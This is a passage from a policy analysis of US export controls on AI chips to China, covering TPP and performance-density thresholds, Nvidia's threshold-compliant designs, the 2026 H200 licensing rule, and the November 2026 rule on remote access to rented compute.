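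The ratio by user also depends on how many chips Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could narrow this only to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. Nobody seriously proposes the upper figure as the likely one. At that figure, Chinese companies would have access to about half of the world's AI computing, and the American lead would disappear.

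## US chip export thresholds since 2022

China's stock includes many unusual versions of Nvidia's chips because US export rules kept changing what the company could sell there. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fall just within the limits in force at the time, and the US government later tightened the limits to cover each of them.

Before 2022, American limits applied mainly to whole computers, measured by CTP and later APP, so a buyer could get around them by linking smaller machines. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. On 7 October BIS published a general threshold for individual chips, so Chinese buyers could no longer get around the limits by linking smaller machines.

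The October rule also kept a licence requirement for chips going into a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defined as a system with a peak performance of at least 100 petaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

### The 2022 rule, the A800 and the H800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

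1. Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, was at least 4,800.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and leaving out its own memory.

The A100, released in 2020, only just met the export thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its NVLink connection runs at 600 gigabytes per second.

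The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by making chips that failed to meet one. The A800, on sale by November 2022, was an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, released in 2023, was an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. It also lost nearly all its 64-bit speed, which matters for physics simulations, but kept the H100's full speed at the precisions AI uses.

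Slow links delay large training runs more than small ones, so the limit on links had a reasonable aim, but software can make up for much of the lost speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, and its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, about 15 per cent, to manage communication while the others did arithmetic. V3 still competed with American models.

### TPP and performance density

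In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links. It kept the speed calculation from the old rule, named it total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. The formula doubles it because each operation includes a multiplication and an addition. Datasheets already count the two separately, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed in teraFLOP/s by the operation's bit length. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest result counts. Only speeds for dense matrices count, not the doubled figures Nvidia gives for sparse ones. The die area includes only silicon made with advanced transistors, roughly the 16-nanometre generation and later.

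For data-centre chips going to China, the rule set these bands:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which can demand a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which can demand a licence |

Three Nvidia chips show how the formulas work:

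| Chip | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence |
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence |
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Free to sell |

The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the chips they came from, so both now needed a licence.

BIS added a density threshold to cover small chips that a buyer could combine. Without it, a company could stay below the 4,800 TPP threshold by splitting an H100 into four chips with a TPP of about 3,960 each. The 2023 rule covers those chips because each would still have the H100's density of 19.4. Ten chips with a TPP of about 1,580 each would fall outside the rule, but the buyer would have ten times as many chips to connect.

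The density test also makes a slow chip expensive to produce. A chip with the H20's TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres of advanced silicon to stay below a density of 3.2. The H20 uses a full-size H100 die with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. A die shrunk in proportion to the H20's speed would cover about 122 square millimetres, but it would have the H100's density and be subject to export controls.

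In practice, a TPP of 2,400 was the limit for a single die that Nvidia could sell without notice. A faster die would need a performance density below 1.6, and therefore an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres, nearly twice that of the largest die that factories can print in one piece. The H20's TPP was within 1.4 per cent of the 2,400 limit.

### What TPP leaves out

The metric's most important omission is memory bandwidth, the H20's main strength. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but about 40 per cent more memory bandwidth, and IFP cites Nvidia's figure of up to twice the H100's performance in running language models. Part of that gain comes from the H200's larger memory capacity. A model with 70 billion parameters fills most of an H100's memory, which leaves little room for users' conversations, so the chip can serve fewer people at once.

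TPP also treats all precisions as interchangeable. A B300 performs 15,000 teraFLOP/s at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 60,000, but only 5,000 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits, which would give a TPP of 40,000. It equals 3.8 H100s by TPP but about 2.5 by 8-bit speed. The higher ratio is right only for developers who can use 4-bit arithmetic throughout.

A limit on each chip also does not control the cost or size of a cluster. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examines the B30A, a chip Nvidia planned for China with half the speed and memory bandwidth of a B300 at a little under half the price. A buyer would need twice as many B30As to match a B300 cluster. IFP estimated that networking would cost twice as much, servers 10 per cent more and energy 20 per cent less. It then weighted these by their shares of a cluster's cost:

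(2 × 0.19) + (1.1 × 0.71) + (0.8 × 0.10) = 1.24

Halving the chip's speed would therefore raise the cost of the same computing by about a quarter, which IFP rounds to 20 per cent. This result is approximate because the prices and specifications came from press reports about an unreleased product. But the H20's performance was cut much more severely, and no similar price discount offset the loss for training.

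### The H20 from lawful export to licence

Nvidia sold the H20 without a licence for more than a year. In April 2025 the government told the company in a private letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. The new requirement covered bandwidth, the main omission in TPP, but it lacked the main advantage of a public threshold because other companies learned about it only from Nvidia's filing to investors. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments.

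The US government reversed its position in July and said it would grant licences for the H20. In August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. But Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security, discouraged companies from buying it and then, according to IFP, banned purchases. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million. IFP estimated from Nvidia's earlier sales that the company had produced about 460,000 H20s that year.

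Within a few months, the US and then China blocked Nvidia's H20, although the chip's specifications had not changed. Total processing performance (TPP) therefore explains why Nvidia built the H20, but not when China could buy it.

In August 2025 President Trump suggested that he might allow exports of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent, which matched the reports about the B30A. His administration decided against it in November. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the older but still powerful H200, and that AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for 25 per cent of the sales, according to JD Supra, a publisher of law firm briefings.

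### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips still need a licence for China, but the Bureau now considers each application on its merits instead of refusing by default.

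| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B30A (as reported) | 30,000 | 4,000 | No |
| B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than 1 per cent below the TPP limit. Regulators seem to have chosen this limit with existing chips in mind, whereas Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with limits already in force.

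The rule also makes it hard to design a new chip to fall just under the limits. A B30A with its 4-bit arithmetic disabled would have a TPP of 18,000 to 20,000 and fall under both limits, but the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Applicants must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch.

The rule also caps volume. A company's exports of a chip to China may not exceed 50 per cent of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could export up to 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. The rule's introduction applies the cap to the amount of product shipped, while the binding text applies it to total TPP, but both produce the same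 limit for a single model.

Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Independent American laboratories must test a sample from each shipment to confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. Earlier chip thresholds relied on the manufacturer's specifications.

The rule sets no limit on link speed, and the bandwidth to memory that a chip reaches over its links can count as link bandwidth. In theory, a designer could use this to get around the memory limit, but not with a new chip, because the rule requires the chip to have already been on sale.

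### Chips approved, stored and delivered

On 19 November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee publicly released licence records under a provision of the export control law (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), companies had applied to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Tencent had approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had approved their licences.

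Together they account for 31 per cent of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it astonishing that such companies had received over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China, but the records show only approvals, and on 11 May they still listed the chips as "approved, not shipped".

Most of the approved chips never reached the mainland. Beijing required its own import licences, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies had to keep most of the chips the US had allowed them to buy outside mainland China. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, yet Nvidia had recorded only $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its latest quarter.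 Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the reported number is too high.

BIS approved 879,868 chips, about seven to twelve times the estimated 75,000 to 130,000 that China received, based on Nvidia's sales figures. The approvals would have met the volume cap only if American customers had received at least 1.76 million of the same models. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because exporters report those numbers to BIS confidentially.

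The approvals were therefore of little practical use in early December 2026, especially since Nvidia had stopped shipping in November. Kress, by then its interim chief executive, did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Investigations continued. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that the House committee held private interviews from 1 to 3 December about H200 and H20 shipments.

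### What exports would do to the American lead

IFP tried to estimate how exports would affect the computing that each country gained in 2026. Its reports compare chips made that year, so the ratios are higher than those for the countries' total stocks. For the B30A, IFP assumed that American companies would make chips equal to 6.89 million B300s, that China would make 167,000, and that American buyers would get three-quarters of whatever American companies did not sell to China. The calculation is then simple:

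American lead = 0.75 × (American production − exports) / (Chinese production + exports)

If factories can expand to meet Chinese demand, exports no longer reduce the American share, and the subtraction drops out.

| Scenario for 2026 | Lead if factories can expand | Lead if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of American chips | 11.7 | 11.2 |
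| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys heavily from all American chip makers | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The 26 per cent figure was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. IFP describes the last row, in which China moves slightly ahead, as extreme. That scenario assumes that even Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their own chips, would sell them to China or build large data centres there.

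IFP used similar scenarios for the H200, with three main changes. It assumed that a given sum would buy China only 70 per cent as much computing, that Beijing would provide up to $15 billion in subsidies, and that some smuggling of Blackwells would continue. Unrestricted H200 exports would then cut the lead from 21 to between 4.0 and 1.3 at 8-bit precision. If American developers could make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, the lead would fall from 49 to between 6.7 and 2.1. (IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.)

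Epoch AI's later production estimates for Nvidia and Huawei, combined with IFP's assumptions about other companies, give a lead of about 21-fold, the same as IFP's starting 8-bit figure. The match is partly luck, because IFP had underestimated production in both countries by about half and the errors cancelled out.

The export forecasts assumed far higher sales than occurred. Using IFP's inputs at 8-bit precision, the lead would have fallen from 21 to between 8 and 9 if every chip that BIS approved had been delivered. The number of chips that probably arrived would have lowered it to 17 or 18. Beijing's import limits therefore did more than the American volume cap to preserve the lead in 2026.

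### Whether the thresholds can be enforced

Supporters of chip thresholds want a rule that exporters and officials can apply without argument. TPP largely provides one, because an exporter can calculate it from a datasheet in a minute. Nvidia's redesigns are evidence that the limits were binding, since the company would not have disabled most of a chip's speed if it could have ignored the rule.

TPP is much less useful once a chip has left the factory, because no chip metric can identify a smuggling front. The committee's records show that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that committee chairman Brian Mast called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found that both had empty offices. It is not clear whether BIS approved sales to them. Nvidia said the review took more than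 half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions. BIS said several agencies took part. Neither reply explains how the two companies came to be in the applications.

Supporters also say the thresholds have widened the gap in computing, which is clearly true for individual chips. In early 2023 China could legally buy the H800, which had the same TPP as the H100. A year later its best legal option from Nvidia was the H20, with 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. The H20 has 4 per cent of the B300's TPP and about 6 per cent of its 8-bit speed, though it has half its memory bandwidth. The government left the 4,800 threshold in place as chips improved, whereas in the 1990s it raised its limits on computers about every year or two.

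The effect on national totals is harder to isolate because American companies also increased their spending greatly, and separate controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory held back Chinese production. Still, IFP's scenarios suggest a large effect. If China had kept its old 26 per cent share of Nvidia's sales, the United States would add about 4 times as much new computing capacity as China, compared with more than 11 times under a ban with some smuggling.

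The case for controls is stronger when chips are scarce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American and allied companies, because even the H200 uses factory capacity that could make newer chips. For example, in March 2026, while regulatory uncertainty held up H200 sales, Nvidia moved capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which American companies had already ordered.

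### Designing to the threshold

Critics say that chip designers will always make chips that fall just within the export limits, as Nvidia has done repeatedly. It produced the A800 within weeks of the 2022 rule and announced the H20 soon after the 2023 rule. It also made the 4090D, a slower version of its RTX 4090 graphics card with a TPP just under 4,800.

Designing chips to fall just under an export threshold is a serious problem mainly when the threshold's metric leaves out something buyers need. Nvidia reduced the link speed of the A800 and H800 to comply with the 2022 rule. Software could partly make up for the slower links, so the rule achieved little while Nvidia could still sell these chips. For the H20, Nvidia reduced arithmetic performance, which software can't replace, but kept the fast memory because the 2023 rule didn't restrict it.

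Running models has become more important since 2023, as companies serve more users and let models reason longer before answering. By 2025, a measure suited to training therefore covered less of the computing that mattered. The January 2026 rule adds a memory bandwidth threshold but sets it above the H200's bandwidth, so it does not restrict the H20's memory advantage.

A proposed law, the AI Overwatch Act, would require notice to Congress before any chip at least as capable as the H20 is sold to adversaries (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025). A House committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 and added a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026).

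### Chinese substitutes

Nvidia's main objection is that controls give Chinese chip makers a protected market. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Kessler defended the January rule on similar grounds when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it, saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The argument is that developers who use Nvidia's chips also write software for them, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei.

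IFP replies that Chinese chip makers are limited by shortages of factories and memory rather than by weak demand. Huawei's reliance on stockpiled foreign memory supports this. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's computing capacity without reducing Huawei's sales. IFP also expected the Chinese government to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever the US government did.

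Events in 2026 cast doubt on both sides' assumptions. Nvidia's argument depended on China buying American chips if it could, but Beijing refused most of the H200s on offer. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing preferred to build demand for its own chip industry. IFP had also expected China to buy many H200s and thought that Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's chips would probably end soon or narrow. It had estimated that Huawei would produce at most 160,000 B300-equivalents by TPP in 2026, while Epoch AI's later estimate converts to about 230,000.

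About half of those chips are 950PRs, which don't use high-bandwidth memory. This is the best evidence that controls encourage substitutes, since Huawei would have had less reason to design around a component it could buy freely. It does not show that the chip thresholds caused the whole shift, because China had made semiconductor self-sufficiency a national goal well before 2022, and Huawei was working around a restriction on memory, not on Nvidia's chips.

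The substitutes are also still worse for training. IFP notes that DeepSeek, which owned Nvidia hardware, failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips after the authorities pushed it to use them. Controls may therefore have sped up the development of Chinese chips while leaving Chinese developers with less computing power for now. How long that lasts depends on Huawei's supply of memory and on whether its software improves.

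## Limits on total and rented computing: the rules of 2025 and 2026

The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023 limited what each chip could do, but not how many permitted chips a country could collect or who could use them after delivery. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed AI chips by country. The rule added up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips a country imported, where a chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the bit length of its arithmetic. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, but in November 2026 it limited the total TPP that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

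### National quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were in tier 1 and faced few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were in tier 3, where the existing controls continued. Most of the world was in tier 2 and had a quota. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), an analysis by an American research firm, gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country for the years 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota in H100s is:

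790,000,000 / 15,832 = about 49,900

A country that bought B300s, with a TPP of 60,000 each, could have imported only about 13,200. At 8-bit precision, those chips would match about 33,000 H100s, a third fewer than the same quota would have allowed, because TPP counts the B300's 4-bit speed.

Chips below the export threshold, such as the H20, did not count towards the quota. The United States could double a country's quota if that country adopted similar controls. Cloud companies from tier 1 countries could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in tier 2 countries outside the quota. In effect, the rule capped only the computing that tier 2 countries obtained without going through a US-vetted provider.

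In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, speakers said the new rule was meant to keep AI leadership in the United States and to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis added that China could still use American chips by renting them, and named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google.

Chip companies and allied governments protested. The quota gave Switzerland the same limit as Saudi Arabia, and Rhodium Group pointed out that the rule gave a tier 2 country no way to move up to tier 1. Many tier 2 countries would probably never have reached 50,000 H100s, but the quota was small for a government that hoped to host a leading AI company. Colossus had four times as many chips in March 2025, and Stargate Abilene had about twenty times as much computing as the quota allowed by November 2026.

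In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how this created uncertainty, because the rule had also put some older BIS guidance into law. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026. The quotas never operated, so there is no evidence of how well officials could have kept a running total for each country.

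The quotas would also have counted chips by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented from a local provider in Malaysia would have come out of Malaysia's quota. ByteDance's reported deal there was for the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s, nearly twice what a tier 2 country could have imported in three years. Without the quotas, no American rule limited the size of such a deal.

### The rental gap

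BIS already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use in its data centre in another country. But the same company could legally rent identical chips from a foreign owner. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Under this view, an export took place when a chip reached the data centre, regardless of who logged in afterwards.

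Chinese companies made heavy use of computing capacity abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, so a count of chips in use today would miss some of the capacity they can expect to receive.

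### Estimates of how much China rents

Cloud providers don't publish how much computing they rent to Chinese companies. Cassia King, who wrote *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* in May 2026, therefore estimated an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is the computing that anyone could have rented:

1. Start with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to the end of 2025.
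2. Subtract sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds. That leaves about 16 million.
3. Subtract the capacity that cloud providers have set aside for leading American AI developers. That leaves about 11 million.
4. Subtract the buyers in Epoch AI's "Other" category that do not appear to rent out their chips. That leaves about 9 million.

King's lower limit of about 670,000 H100e is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies had disclosed. King thought the true figure was probably close to this if the reports were accurate. That seems a little low, because companies don't have to announce rentals and reporters won't have found them all. ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million with a simulation that allowed for such uncertainty. Both figures rely on public reports of the same market, so they are not fully independent.

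Analysts can also try to infer rentals by subtracting the computing found in China from the computing China needs. ChinaTalk suggested that its estimate of that need might show how much Chinese companies rent. Its original estimate was 2.8 million H100e, which is 1 million more than the 1.8 million it found in China. But if idle time is counted only once, the need falls to 1.4 million, less than the stock in China, and the subtraction no longer implies any rentals. Analysts need to know much more about how busy Chinese chips are before they can measure rentals this way.

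The size of the rentals relative to China's own stock is also uncertain. King wrote that 1 million rented H100e would raise China's computing by at least 80 per cent, evidently assuming a smaller stock than ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. Using ChinaTalk's figure, 1 million rented H100e would add 56 per cent and 670,000 would add 37 per cent.

IFP later forecast rapid growth in China's rented computing. Авдеев (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, reports that IFP expected China's remote access to grow from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. IFP expected China's total access to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same period, so rentals would supply more than two-fifths of the increase. The forecast predates the United States' restrictions on rentals in November. Even the 2026 figure could be too low, however, if Oracle's South-East Asian cluster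 for ByteDance reached its expected size.

### The August 2026 review

The US government had no count of its own. In August 2026, BIS enforcement staff began to map where Chinese companies were getting Nvidia's chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. They drew up one list of countries with black markets that moved chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for an enforcement office, because remote use was legal.

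The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia hardware and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. BIS enforcement staff began the review a few days later. The model's performance gave officials a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of how many chips Moonshot used, because better methods can also produce a strong model.

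Officials could use a list of countries to decide where to direct checks, but not to measure how much computing Chinese companies rented. It was also unclear what BIS could do with the results. Its powers concern the movement of goods. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give it authority over remote access, but the Senate had not yet approved it. The Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, including one on sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

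### The rule of 19 November 2026

Three months later, BIS acted without waiting for the Senate. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when a party to the transaction knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million aggregate TPP.

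The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so the data centre itself may be in Norway or Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

The rule controls the delivery of chips to the data centre, not the rental itself. BIS probably chose this approach to avoid doubts about its authority over cloud services. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips. One already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals outright.

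Recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption matters to ByteDance, whose main business depends on them.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are due monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it plans to rent computing above the threshold to Chinese customers there.

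### What 12 million TPP allows

The threshold corresponds to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,832) or exactly 200 B300s (12,000,000 / 60,000). An operator that rented Chinese companies 25 servers with eight B300s each would reach the limit without exceeding it.

| Chip | Chips at the threshold | H100e at 8 bits | Total memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 758 | 2,500 |
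| H200 | 758 | 758 | 3,600 |
| B300 | 200 | 500 | 1,600 |

The threshold thus has the same weaknesses as TPP has as a measure of single chips. A Chinese company that wants to run models within the limit would do best to rent H200s, because the number allowed has over twice the memory bandwidth and one and a half times the 8-bit performance of the number of B300s allowed.

The permitted amount of computing is small by the standards of 2026, when a leading American site has more than a thousand times as much, but it is enough to train a useful model. The threshold also allows 758 H800s. With these, a company could repeat the final training run for DeepSeek's V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, in about five months (2.788 million chip-hours / 758), though not the failed runs and experiments that came before it. The company could not realistically train a leading model of 2026 on one such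 cluster.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a violation near the threshold. Running 758 H100s takes about 1.2 megawatts, according to the power formula in the 2025 census of AI supercomputers. Satellite images are useful for sites a hundred times that size, but even there they don't show who the tenants are.

### What an operator has to measure

Data centre operators and chip exporters do most of the work of applying the rule, and they have to investigate their customers. Operators know how many chips they have installed, but it is harder for them to work out how much TPP they provide to Chinese companies.

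Cloud customers share machines and change how much they rent from hour to hour. Suppose a Chinese company uses 3,000 H100s for six hours every night. It then has 47.5 million TPP during those hours, four times the threshold. Its average over the day is equivalent to 750 H100s, just below the threshold. TPP measures speed, so the peak seems the more natural figure to compare with the threshold, but an average would better reflect how much work the company could do. An operator also has to decide how to treat capacity that a customer has reserved but isn't using.

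The threshold's effect also depends on whether operators add their customers' computing together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If twenty small Chinese companies each rent 40 H100s in the same building, none comes near the threshold alone, but their combined 800 chips exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

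The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers are under the limit individually, but if they are linked, their total of 1,000 exceeds it. The largest cloud companies run their regions roughly as linked data centres, so the provision probably affects them more than small operators with one site. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

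A Chinese developer could still split its rentals among unrelated providers. If ten providers each rented it 700 H100s, it would have 7,000 without any provider reaching the threshold. Chips scattered this way would suit serving users better than training a large model. Splitting could not easily replace everything China rents, though, because 1 million H100e would take more than 1,300 separate data centres at 758 H100s per site.

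Ownership will probably be the hardest thing to establish. A company in Singapore may have a parent in the Cayman Islands but be run from Beijing, or it may resell capacity to customers the data centre never meets. BIS expects operators to investigate both direct and indirect ownership or control, which can take a long time even for a government with subpoena powers. For example, American officials investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying computing to Chinese customers, but BIS did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after months of delay and a public scandal.

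The recommender exemption depends on what the chips are used for, but an operator that rents out whole machines may not see which programs its customers run. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, so a customer could rent chips to recommend videos and train a language model on them overnight. Counting chips would not reveal this. The operator would need workload records or would have to trust the customer.

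An older private limit avoided some of these problems because it was set as a percentage. A week before the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a quota of 51 per cent for non-Chinese customers. If the quota applies to capacity, a centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the government's threshold.

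### The government's case and the objections

BIS argues that a Chinese company barred from owning certain chips because of what it could do with them should not be able to do the same things by renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aligns the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) BIS also warns that models trained or run on such computing could help foreign forces develop weapons, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation.

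The argument from consistency is strong, but BIS did not publish an estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rent or how much of it the rule would remove. Public estimates suggest that the rented amount is large. ChinaTalk's total for China would fall by more than a third without rented chips, and the gap between Pilz and Khan's ratios by location and by user also suggests substantial renting. There is no published derivation of the threshold like the one Goodman and colleagues attempted for supercomputers in 1995.

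Industry objects partly to how the rule was made. Johnson notes that BIS relied on its powers under a 2018 export control law to issue the rule without the usual advance notice and chance to comment. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This may matter in practice because BIS has to answer companies' questions about a text that other agencies drafted.

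Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals can be disputed. Operators signed multi-year contracts while BIS's published opinions treated remote access as outside its rules. If the government now maintains that some of those deals were already unlawful, companies that followed its old guidance could face penalties.

Another weakness is that the rule applies only when a chip is exported. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas never leaves the country, so Chinese customers could apparently still rent it. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese company would get the same computing from a site in Texas as from one in Malaysia, although supporters of the rule could reply that American authorities can inspect the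 Texas site far more easily.

The first effects came quickly. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. These reports are second-hand, and the Megaspeed scandal may explain part of the reaction, but they suggest that companies expected licences to be slow or hard to get.

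### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Two weeks after the rule took effect, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimated how far American policy could change the lead in computing by 2030. In one scenario, President Trump strikes a deal with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing from the large American cloud providers. In the other, the United States strictly enforces its limits on remote access, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

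| US lead in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American clouds | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
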